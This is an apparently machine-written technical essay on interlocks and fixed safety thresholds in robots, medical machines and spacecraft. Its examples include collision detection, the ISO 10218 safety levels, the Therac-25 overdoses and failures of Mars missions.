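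The European figures come to roughly one lost Slocum for every three years at sea. In *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*, Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016) report one loss per 8.6 years for Spray, a glider they developed. They argue that the European figures reflect buyers' early experience more than what gliders can do with a dedicated team. The comparison is weak evidence about which abort system is better, because there were only three Slocum losses and the gliders had different crews and operated in different waters.

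Autosub6000's operators set a depth trip for each survey. They choose a depth shallower than the shallowest seabed in the area, so that the vehicle aborts before it can hit the bottom (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2008, *Autosub6000*). On its first deep dive, the vehicle also paused at 1,000 m and circled. If it had not received an acoustic "continue" command within an hour, it would have dropped its weights and surfaced, so it would have come back even if the acoustic link had failed. Brito (2015), in *Reliability Case Notes No. 8*, counts 68 missions over the following five years, eight of which ended early.

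Aborts can also be spurious. On an earlier vehicle, Autosub, the emergency system dropped its weight spontaneously several times during the last 24 of the 240 missions that Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) analyse in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*. A spurious abort in open water wastes a weight and some time, but under an ice shelf it can lead to the loss of the vehicle, because the ice blocks the way to the surface. Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. The *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) gives an abort command and a loss of power as equally likely causes, though nobody could recover the vehicle to check.

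A justified abort can also fail. In September 2013, Tethys, a long-range vehicle from a Californian research institute, was at the surface when the mechanism that shifts its battery to balance it broke. On its next dive, it sank steeply, nose first, and hit the seabed. Its protection system detected the fault 53 minutes after the dive began, inflated the buoyancy bladder and dropped the emergency weight. The vehicle was still pitched downwards and could not rise. It washed up on a beach 8 km away 27 hours later.

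*A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System for a Long Range* (Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues, 2016) describes the remedy, a detector that compares the vehicle's intended motion with its actual motion. It raises a flag if, for three consecutive five-second intervals, the tail surfaces are steering upwards by more than a set angle while the vehicle keeps sinking or stays steeply nose-down. On the recorded data from the accident, it found the fault about one minute into the dive. During a sea trial, it also flagged a steep dive by a sister vehicle, which had earlier dropped its emergency weight to float higher and improve its satellite contact in rough seas. The weight had been in the tail, and without it the nose dropped by more than 40 degrees.

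### Torque limits and slip clutches

The simplest load protection in an electric joint is a cap on the motor current. Joint torque is roughly the product of the current, the motor's torque constant and the gear ratio. With a torque constant of 0.1 N m per ampere and a 100:1 gearbox, a cap of 10 A limits the joint to about 100 N m, or 200 N of force half a metre from the joint.

Gravity makes the force depend on direction. Suppose the joint needs 60 N m to hold the arm level. When the arm pushes up, only 40 N m is left, which gives 80 N at half a metre. When the arm presses down on a hand resting on a table, its weight adds to the motor's torque, and the force can reach 320 N. A cap low enough to make the downward push harmless would leave the joint too weak to lift the arm.

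A current cap also can't limit the shock of a collision. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 100:1 gearbox resists a change in joint speed as if its inertia were 100² times larger, or 1 kg m². If the joint is turning at one radian per second and an obstacle stops it in 10 milliseconds, the rotor's momentum alone puts an average of 100 N m through the gears, even if the motor current is zero.

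A slip clutch between the gearbox and the arm can absorb that shock. A spring presses friction discs together, and they slide when the torque exceeds a value set by the design:

slip torque = friction coefficient × spring force × mean radius × number of friction faces

A clutch with four faces, a friction coefficient of 0.3, a spring force of 2,000 N and a mean radius of 4 cm slips at 96 N m. Like a relief valve, it works without power or a sensor, but the torque at which it slips depends on the condition of the discs. If oil lowers the coefficient to 0.2, the clutch slips at 64 N m, barely enough to hold the arm in the previous example. After a slip, a position sensor on the motor no longer gives the angle of the arm, so the joint needs another sensor on the output side.

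### Force and pressure limits for contact with people

A clutch that protects a robot's gearbox may still let the robot's arm injure someone. ISO's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066, set separate limits for each region of the body. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that in February 2025 ISO moved the specification's content into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications.

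The limits distinguish quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, from transient contact, in which it pushes a body part that is free to move. The 2016 text permits a clamping force of 65 N on the face and 140 N on the chest or hand. For transient contact, it permits twice as much force on the chest and hand but makes no such allowance for the face.

Each body region also has a pressure limit, which matters most for edges and corners. The limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm² during clamping. A padded arm that presses on the chest with 140 N over 5 cm² produces 28 N/cm². The same force through a 1 cm² corner produces 140 N/cm², which exceeds the pressure limit even though the force is within its own limit.

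The limits are based on research into when contact starts to hurt, as Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues note in *Safe Robot Reflexes*. For the pressure values, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe with increasing force against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they reported pain. ISO set the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the results. About three quarters of the recorded pain thresholds were therefore at or below the limit, so contact at the limit would hurt most people slightly. Pain starts well before injury, which leaves some margin, but the volunteers did not include children or frail people.

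To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the 2016 text treats the body region as a spring. All the energy of the collision goes into compressing it:

½ μv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(μk)

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the body region. The reduced mass μ is m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H), where m_R and m_H are the moving masses of the robot and the body region. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg. A collision at 1 m/s then produces a peak force of about 450 N. This is above the transient limit of 280 N, so the arm has to slow to 0.63 m/s.

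### Why reaction time matters more for an arm than for a motor

Suppose a robot's arm moves at 1 m/s, and the robot needs 100 milliseconds to detect a person and begin braking. The arm travels 10 cm before it starts to slow down. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels another 10 cm before it stops.

The same 100-millisecond delay hardly affects a motor's thermal protection. A Go2 motor that produces 60 W more heat than it sheds takes about seven minutes to warm from 25 °C to its shutdown temperature of 86 °C. During the delay it warms by 0.014 °C, far less than its temperature sensor's error.

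Reducing the arm's speed shortens both parts of the stopping distance. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 limits a robot's reduced-speed function to 250 mm/s. At that speed, the arm travels 2.5 cm during the reaction time and about 0.6 cm while braking.

The person may be moving too. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 48 cm in the 0.3 seconds that the faster arm takes to stop. A robot meant to stop before contact must therefore start reacting when the person is at least 68 cm away, plus an allowance for sensor error. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring.

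If the robot detects a person only by touching them, a delay of 100 milliseconds is too long to soften the first blow, because the force in the chest example peaks about 28 milliseconds after contact. Vorndamme and colleagues conclude that a control system cannot actively reduce the force in this first phase, so it has to be limited beforehand, for example with a lighter arm, soft covers, flexible joints or a lower speed.

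Control can help in the second phase, when the arm keeps pressing, because a stop that comes too late to reduce the first impact can still prevent crushing. Vorndamme and colleagues attribute most real injuries, especially deaths, to this phase, which is why a fast stop became the standard response to a collision.

### Collision detection and its threshold

Many arms detect contact without a touch-sensitive skin. A computer predicts the torque that each joint should need for its current motion and compares it with the measured torque:

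predicted torque = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) + friction

The symbols q, q̇ and q̈ stand for the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints. The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the arm, the second accounts for forces caused by its motion, such as centrifugal force, and the third is the torque needed to support its weight. If the measured and predicted torques differ by more than a threshold, the robot treats the difference as a collision and stops. The Tethys detector also compares expected with actual behaviour.

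Subtracting the predicted torque from the measured torque solves the gravity problem of a simple torque cap. A joint can use 60 N m to hold up its arm and still react to an unexpected 10 N m. But the prediction is never exact, so the threshold has to be larger than the normal prediction error.

Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 N m and are independent from one check to the next. The computer checks 1,000 times a second. The two middle columns of the table show how hard a person must push at right angles to the arm, at two distances from the joint, to reach the threshold.

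| Threshold | Push at 0.5 m | Push at 0.1 m | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 N m | 12 N | 60 N | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 N m | 16 N | 80 N | 16 seconds |
| 10 N m | 20 N | 100 N | 29 minutes |
| 12 N m | 24 N | 120 N | 6 days |

If the threshold is too low, the robot stops so often without cause that it can't do its work, and operators may raise the threshold or switch the detection off. With a high threshold, the robot misses contacts, especially those close to the joint, where a large force produces little torque. At 0.1 m from the joint, even the 8 N m setting allows a force above the 65 N limit for a clamped face. A force that points at the joint's axis produces no torque there, so the robot needs another joint or a force sensor to detect it.

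Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold reduces false trips from random errors. With the 6 N m threshold, three consecutive readings would exceed it by chance only about once in 14 hours. The extra two milliseconds add 2 mm of travel at 1 m/s. Raanan and colleagues use the same method over a longer period, since a vehicle deep under water has time to wait 15 seconds.

Repeated readings don't help when an error persists. If the robot holds a 1 kg object that its model does not include, half a metre from the joint, gravity adds a constant error of about 5 N m. In the direction of that error, a 10 N m threshold has only half its margin left, and the robot will make spurious trips several times a second. In the opposite direction, a person has to push with 30 N instead of 20 N before the robot reacts. Friction that changes as the gearbox warms up has a similar effect. A better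 model reduces both spurious trips and missed contacts, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

After detecting a collision, the robot has to respond in a way that suits the contact. A rigid stop is right if the arm has only brushed someone, but if it has pinned a hand against a table, stopping can keep the hand trapped. Vorndamme and colleagues therefore propose choosing among responses that engineers have tested in advance for each situation. In one, the motors support only the arm's own weight, so that the trapped person can push the arm away. This response depends on an accurate model of the load. If the arm is carrying an object that the model leaves out, the arm will sink onto the hand.

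## Why fixed rules can be predicted and audited

An engineer who fits a relief valve or a thermal shutdown can say in advance what it will do. The argument for relying on such interlocks is that each depends on only a few measurements, so an engineer can write down its response to every possible reading, and a tester can confirm that response at the trip point. The argument also relies on the interlock working independently of the controller it guards, and on engineers being able to estimate how often its hardware will fail. If these claims hold, someone who had no part in building the robot can check its protection.

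These reasons all hold for a bimetal switch, but most need qualifying once an interlock includes software, several sensors or a connection to the robot's main computer.

### Few inputs and a complete description

Take a motor that loses power at 90 °C and that a person can restart once it has cooled below 70 °C. With a response to a broken sensor added, four rows describe everything the thermal shutdown can do:

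| Sensor reading | If the motor is running | If the motor has shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 °C | Keeps running | Stays off until a person restarts it |
| 70 °C to just under 90 °C | Keeps running | Stays off |
| 90 °C or more | Shuts down | Stays off |
| No valid reading | Shuts down | Stays off |

Under a fixed temperature rule, the robot's speed, its load and the slope of the ground affect the outcome only through the temperature. By contrast, Qian and colleagues' walking policy for the Unitree A1 takes in four numbers for each of twelve motors, or 48 before counting the tilt of the body or the commanded speed. If each of those 48 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations, far too many to list.

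Having few inputs also limits what an interlock can detect. The casebook *What Went Wrong?*, in its chapter *Control*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm worked as specified, but it measured pressure when its designers needed to know whether water was available.

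### Testing at the trip point

To test the thermal shutdown, a technician can warm the sensor to 89 °C and then 91 °C, let it cool to 71 °C and then 69 °C, disconnect it, and time each response. A few tests are enough for a simple switch, because a bimetal strip that opens the circuit at 91 °C bends further at 120 °C and keeps the circuit open. The technician should heat the sensor itself, because an artificial signal fed into the electronics would not reveal a sensor that has come loose from the motor.

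With software, a successful test is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six known cases in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. One of the machine's safety checks was meant to keep the beam off unless a turntable was in the right position. During set-up, the program ran a routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was at zero.

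The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong position. A tester who left the turntable in the wrong position and pressed the button at random moments would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

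An auditor who read only the turntable rule, which fits in one sentence, would have approved it. An audit therefore also has to check the program or circuit that carries out the rule.

Test results also go out of date. HSE rates protective functions by their probability of failing on demand if they have to act no more than once a year. Suppose an interlock has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of failing without anyone noticing. If a technician tests and repairs it every year, the chance that it is broken when it has to act averages 0.2 per cent. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average over that period is about 2 per cent. An article from SOE, a British society of engineers, describes an engineer who opened an interlocked gate and entered a machine, which restarted because the interlock had failed. The article adds that periodic checks on interlocks and emergency stops don't always happen.

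### Independence and the Therac-25

The Therac-25 offered two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours, it used a weak electron beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it used a beam with about 100 times the current, which struck a target to produce X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the magnets, target and filter into position. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could burn through the patient.

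An earlier model, the Therac-20, offered the same two treatments. Its designers added a computer to a machine that could already work without one, and kept the machine's mechanical interlocks and the separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), moved much of this work to software and chose to leave out some of the hardware protection.

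The two models shared some of their program code, including a fault that appeared when an operator quickly corrected the treatment settings. The Therac-25 took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction typed during that time. This happened twice within three weeks in 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, and both patients died from the overdoses. The first patient's prescription was for 180 rads (the unit of radiation dose then in use), but simulations of the accident gave 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

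Students at the University of Chicago trained on a Therac-20 with the same fault. Its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class started. After the Texas accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to certain ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had been only a nuisance.

The same programming error occurred in the Therac-20, which had separate hardware protection, and in a machine without it, which is unusually direct evidence for independent protection. But the Therac-20's hardware protected patients so well that nobody looked for the fault behind the blown fuses. Engineers therefore need to record and investigate trips even when no harm follows.

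After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant advised AECL to add a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL instead improved the existing switches and the software that read them. In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, it announced the separate sensor, a hardware interlock for the turntable, and a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse.

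An auditor can judge whether a robot's interlock is independent by tracing what it shares with the controller, such as a sensor, a power supply or a processor. Even with separate wiring, an interlock is not independent if the controller, or an intruder on the network, can change its stored trip point, for example from 90 °C to 190 °C. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), therefore includes requirements for setting the parameters of safety functions and for cybersecurity.

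### Failing towards the safe state

An independent interlock can still break, so designers try to make the most likely faults lead to the safe state. For example, a relay in a motor's supply can be designed to stay closed only while current flows through its coil, so a broken wire, a loose plug or a dead battery stops the motor. Many robot arms have brakes that work similarly. Current holds them open, and springs close them when the current stops.

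Temperature sensors need more care. In a common type of thermistor, resistance falls as the temperature rises. A broken wire has almost infinite resistance, and the electronics register this as extreme cold, so the motor could burn out without the measured temperature reaching the trip point. The thermal shutdown in the table therefore also acts when there is no valid reading.

This approach doesn't work where the safe state itself needs power, as with a battery heater or a legged robot on a staircase.

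### Redundant channels and self-tests

For more serious hazards, designers use two protection channels, each with its own sensor, electronics and relay. The two relays are wired in series in the motor's power supply, so if the contacts of one weld together, the other can still stop the motor.

Two channels also trip spuriously twice as often as one. If each channel trips spuriously once in ten years, a fleet of 1,000 robots will have about 200 such trips a year instead of 100. Some designers use three channels and require two to agree. A single faulty channel then can't cause a trip or prevent one, but the robot has to carry and power a third set of parts.

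A second channel is of little use if the first has been broken for years, so self-tests are meant to find such faults. The electronics can switch an output off for a thousandth of a second, too briefly for the motor to react, and check that the voltage drops. They can also compare two sensors that should agree. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect.

A short calculation shows what limits redundancy. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 62 years on average, or 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, and a perfect self-test runs once a day. If the failures are independent, both channels will be broken at once only when the second fails before the next test finds the first:

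rate of double failure = (1.84 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 = 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

If one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both channels together, this adds 0.02 × 1.84 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about 450 times the rate from independent failures. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from shared causes, so testing more often would hardly help.

DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from the German accident insurers to the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1, lists contamination, overheating and short circuits among these causes. Under the standard, designs earn points for eight kinds of countermeasure, and a design with redundant or tested channels needs at least 65 points out of 100. The score is a rough judgement and is less certain than a relay's failure rate.

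Identical channels also share any mistake in their design. Two temperature sensors on a motor's case would give matching readings and both miss a winding that overheats quickly. Pairing one sensor with an I²t estimate avoids this weakness.

### Performance levels and failure rates

ISO 13849-1 grades protective functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level on both scales includes a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, those that leave the function unable to act when needed. The last column below converts these rates into dangerous failures per year among 1,000 continuously running robots, each with one such function.

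| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures a year in 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

A designer chooses a level by considering how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way.

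One of the routes to compliance in ISO 10218-1:2025 allows at most 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within level d. A year has 8,760 hours, so the yearly figure for one robot is:

4.43 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 = 0.0039, or about 0.4 per cent

In a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously, a safety function at the permitted limit would fail about four times a year. If the robots run for only 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would have about one such failure a year. But a robot has several safety functions, and five of them at the limit would bring the continuously running fleet to about 20 failures a year. A failure is not itself an accident, but someone may get hurt if the robot needs the lost function before anyone finds the fault.

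The odd-looking number came out of years of debate, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices who sat on the committee. It corresponds to a single channel that fails dangerously once in 62 years on average and whose self-tests detect 90 per cent of those failures, leaving 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ per hour undetected. Without the tests, the channel would reach only performance level c. The model in ISO 13849-1 gives a higher total failure rate, largely because the test equipment can fail too.

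A manufacturer can't easily confirm such a rate by watching its robots. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would need about 770 robot-years without a dangerous failure, and it would have to test for hidden failures during that time. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on mass-produced relays, sensors and chips. The accuracy of the result depends on the quality of those data and on whether the robot's parts work under conditions similar to those in which the data were collected. A relay's failure rate in a heated factory may be a poor guide to its failure rate on the Moon.

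### What a failure rate leaves out

These calculations cover random hardware failures but not systematic faults, such as an undersized part or a programming error, which are present from the design stage. DGUV attributes a large share of systematic faults to software. The Analog Devices engineer argues in ELE Times that systematic faults are a greater concern than random ones in complex technology.

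AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was misleading because it excluded programming errors, on the assumption that testing had dealt with them. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL said its new switches and software had reduced the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude, although it was not certain what had caused the accident. Staff at the Yakima hospital later cited that figure to explain why they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed striped burns in December 1985.

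Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, decision makers had concluded from a risk calculation that the accident couldn't happen. These cases show that a low calculated risk is no reason to dismiss a report of harm. We can't infer from them how often such calculations are right, because she looked only at systems that had failed.

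Leveson prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions on evidence that can be verified by observation, measurement or testing, and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. By 2017, it had lost none that SUBSAFE covered. Other changes over those decades may have contributed, so we can't tell from this record whether excluding probabilities helped. An engineer working on a robot's interlock can use both predicted failure rates to compare hardware designs and recorded tests to show that the finished machine works.

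### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set much the same requirement for all safety-related control functions. They had to reach performance level d with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable protection, or meet a comparable SIL 2 requirement. In practice, this usually meant two channels. The 2025 edition has largely replaced this blanket rule with a list of safety functions, each with a default level. IBF Solutions gives these examples from Part 2, which covers complete robot installations:

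| Safety function | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Always | d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Always | d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop can have a lower level because it is a backup that a person operates. A protective stop has to act by itself, for example when someone walks into the robot's working area. A designer can depart from the default level after a more thorough risk assessment.

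Part 1, which covers the robot alone, also created a class for small and weak robots. According to ELE Times, the limits are a mass of 10 kg, a speed of 250 mm/s and a force of 50 N. IBF Solutions says this class usually has to meet level b.

The other robots no longer need two channels if the rate of dangerous failures stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two specialists at a maker of robot controls, asks whether single-channel safety will follow. ELE Times expects the change to make robots cheaper and allow new sensors, such as cameras that measure distance. Anyone can check a circuit diagram for a second relay, but an auditor assessing a single channel has to rely more on the data behind its failure rate and the claimed coverage of its self-tests.

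The standard applies to robots in workplaces that only working adults may enter. It excludes underwater, airborne, space, military, medical and consumer robots, as well as hazards from nuclear environments and from severe conditions outside the manufacturer's specifications, such as extreme climates and use in freezers. Many of the robots that face the harshest temperatures and pressures are therefore outside its scope, including the lunar rover MoonRanger and the Slocum underwater glider. Their designers can borrow the standard's methods, but they can't use its list of functions as a checklist for hazards such as cold batteries or leaking hulls.

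### What an outsider can check

An outsider can check an industrial robot's safety functions against the list in ISO 10218, inspect the circuits, recalculate the failure rates and repeat the tests. The revision of the standard is meant to spell out requirements that earlier editions only implied, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The standard costs $244 or more, and DGUV offers a free program, SISTEMA, for calculating performance levels.

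Outsiders still depend on the manufacturer for information. When hospitals asked for the Therac-25's source code in 1987, AECL refused. Its quality assurance manager said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them. The hospitals' physicists learned more by experiment. In Tyler, Fritz Hager worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, then practised typing fast enough to trigger it at will.

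Even full access to a program's code may not be enough to audit it. AECL later hired a consultant to inspect the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no sequence of steps that would produce an error, but the code was so complex and the time so short that the inspection gave little confidence in it. AECL responded by adding computer-independent interlocks for both functions, with circuits that an inspector could understand without first understanding the program.

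### Hazards that nobody listed

An interlock can pass every test and still leave people in danger, because auditors check it against a specification that may be incomplete. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements and only a few to programming errors like those in the Therac-25. Similarly, DGUV says that machine controls in general can reduce a risk only if someone has defined the protective function correctly from the start.

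British data support this view. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* summarises an analysis of 34 control-system incidents. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent, and changes after commissioning caused another 20 per cent. Design and implementation accounted for only 15 per cent. The sample is small, covers many industries and dates from 1995, although HSE said in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings were still valid.

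Lists of hazards also change. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) reports that the list of significant hazards in Part 2 grew from three pages to eight. Some of the added hazards come from new uses of robots, such as working alongside people without a fence. A robot already used this way before 2025 could have passed an audit against the old list without anyone considering those hazards.

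Designers can reduce this problem by measuring something close to the harm, because they then have to foresee the dangerous condition but not every way of reaching it. The circuit that AECL added in 1987 stops the beam after one excessive pulse, whether the cause is a typing error, a counter that returns to zero or a fault that nobody has yet found. A relief valve likewise opens at its set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise.

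Measuring a quantity closely tied to the harm does not help when the interlock's own action creates the danger. A legged robot may fall when its motors lose power, and someone can verify that the cutoff happens at exactly 90 °C without considering where the robot might be standing.

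## Where fixed thresholds fail

A fixed rule can fail because a part breaks, but it can also do harm when every part works as intended. Several cases come from Mars, where nobody can replace a switch by hand, and they are well documented because NASA publishes accounts of what went wrong. These cases don't show how often fixed thresholds fail, because nobody reports the times a threshold works, such as when a heater comes on as it should.

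### A heater stuck on

A switch failed on NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity, so its controllers could not turn off a heater in its robotic arm. According to JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004), the heater's thermostat still turned it off during the day but left it on all night, even when the rover didn't need a warm arm.

During the three-month primary mission, the rover had enough energy to operate despite this. By late May 2004, the approach of winter and dust on the solar panels had reduced the supply, and the heater was using about a third of what the panels produced. On many days the rover could work for only one or two hours.

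In April, engineers had sent the rover new software with a "deep sleep" mode, which shut it down more completely overnight. Deep sleep cut power to the arm heater, but also to a heater that protected the Mini-TES, an instrument that identifies minerals by their infrared light. Tests on Earth indicated that cold would ruin a salt disc inside the instrument somewhere between −50 and −60 °C. Thermal models predicted that it would reach about −48 °C in deep sleep, and colder nights were coming.

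The team tried deep sleep once, on 6 May, then waited until the Mini-TES had finished its most important observations. They planned to use deep sleep often from 27 May, accepting the risk to the instrument in return for several more hours of work a day.

The thermostat measured only the arm's temperature, but the arm's need for heat also depended on whether anyone planned to use it and how much energy the rover had left. Controllers could use the switch to take these factors into account. When the switch failed, the thermostat alone controlled the heating.

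### Two protections in conflict

Three years later, dust storms cut Opportunity's solar power for more than a month. From 18 July 2007, the team kept the rover nearly inactive to save energy. Because electronics give off heat when they run, the inactivity made them colder at night, even though the storm had warmed the air outside. According to JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Status Report* (2007), the electronics had cooled to −37 °C by the end of July. Survival heaters would switch on if the temperature fell about 2 °C further.

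Those heaters protected the electronics, but they could have used more power than the solar panels were producing and soon drained the batteries. Keeping the rover inactive saved energy but also brought it closer to the trip point at which the heaters would switch on and use up that energy.

The team responded by running the electronics longer each day so that their own heat would keep them above the trip point. This also used energy, but the team could decide how much. The project manager, John Callas, warned of a real risk that the plan would trigger another protection, the low-power fault, which disconnects the batteries and puts the rover to sleep. The rover then checks once each Martian day whether it has enough energy to wake up and contact Earth. Callas said the rover might have stayed asleep for days, weeks or even months.

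A technician could have tested the survival heaters and the low-power fault separately on Earth, and both would have passed. The conflict appears only when the electronics are cold and the batteries are low at the same time. Finding such conflicts in advance means checking the rules against each other, and the number of checks grows quickly. Three rules make three pairs and twenty rules make 190, not counting combinations of three or more rules.

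Designers can settle a conflict between rules in advance by deciding which one gives way. On a solar-powered robot, there is a case for protecting the battery before running the heaters, since the heaters stop anyway once the battery is empty. But the electronics may not survive the cold while the heaters are off.

### A setting that no longer fits

Engineers faced that choice with Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that flew on Mars. NASA designed it for up to five flights in 30 Martian days. By May 2022 it had made 28 flights over more than a year, winter was coming, and dust was blocking sunlight from its solar panel. Its heaters came on when the battery fell below −15 °C, and the air cooled to about −80 °C at night.

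In NASA's *Ingenuity Adapts for Mars Winter Operations*, team leader Teddy Tzanetos writes that the helicopter's battery was about 68 per cent charged at sunset but needed at least 70 per cent to power everything overnight. The team expected the shortfall to grow from two percentage points to seven by the winter solstice in July.

Because of the small shortfall, the heaters drained the battery below a lower limit, at which the chip that controlled the heaters and kept the time lost power. The helicopter therefore stayed warm for only part of the night and then went cold. Its clock also reset, so it woke at the wrong time and, on 3 May, missed a communications session with the rover Perseverance, which relays its data. On 5 May, Perseverance listened for almost the whole day and picked up the helicopter's signal.

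Controllers then lowered the heaters' trip point from −15 to −40 °C, as NASA reported that month. In −80 °C air, holding a battery at −40 °C takes about 38 per cent less heat than holding it at −15 °C, because the temperature difference is 40 degrees instead of 65. But the team mainly wanted to keep the heaters off altogether, so that the helicopter would shut down early in the night and the battery would keep the charge it had collected during the day. This exposed the electronics to the full cold, although many of them were ordinary commercial parts not designed for it.

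The −15 °C setting suited a helicopter with enough charge to stay warm until morning. When the battery held too little charge to last the night, the same setting wasted energy and the helicopter still got cold. No single setting is right in both situations, but a rule that also took account of the battery's charge at sunset could have used a different setting for each.

Lowering the trip point did not solve the energy shortage. Tzanetos's models suggested that keeping the electronics warm overnight would be extremely hard or impossible at any setting. NASA's *Perseverance's Four-Legged Companion is Ready* reports that the inclinometer, which measures tilt, failed soon after the cold nights began, and that the lack of energy later grounded the helicopter for two months. The helicopter didn't stay warm through a whole night again until January 2023, after some 260 Martian days.

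Another fixed protection helped it survive that long. Each morning, a "Lazarus circuit" used the first solar power to thaw and charge the battery before starting the rest of the electronics. This worked even though the clock had lost the time.

### A false touchdown signal

NASA permanently lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, after the spacecraft turned away from Earth to enter the Martian atmosphere. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as an interlock that shut down the descent engines too early.

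The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the software read every 10 milliseconds. Two consecutive touchdown readings from any one leg counted as a landing, but the software was not supposed to act on them until radar showed the lander had descended to 40 m.

The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 m, and the movement could briefly set off the sensors. The software was already reading them, and it stored a touchdown if it got two such readings in a row. At 40 m, about a minute later, it checked whether any sensor was still signalling a touchdown, which would have meant the sensor was faulty. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed the check. But the software had never erased the stored touchdown, so it shut down the engines. According to the JPL Special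 Review Board, the lander would then have fallen the remaining 40 m and hit the ground at about 22 m/s.

How likely this was depends on how long the false signal lasted. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can never produce two in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always does. In between, the probability is:

probability of two readings = (duration in milliseconds − 10) / 10

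A 12-millisecond signal has a 20 per cent chance of registering as a touchdown, and a 16-millisecond signal has a 60 per cent chance. In two tests at Martian temperatures, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander built for a 2001 mission. The signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Each test produced at least one signal long enough to shut down the engines for certain.

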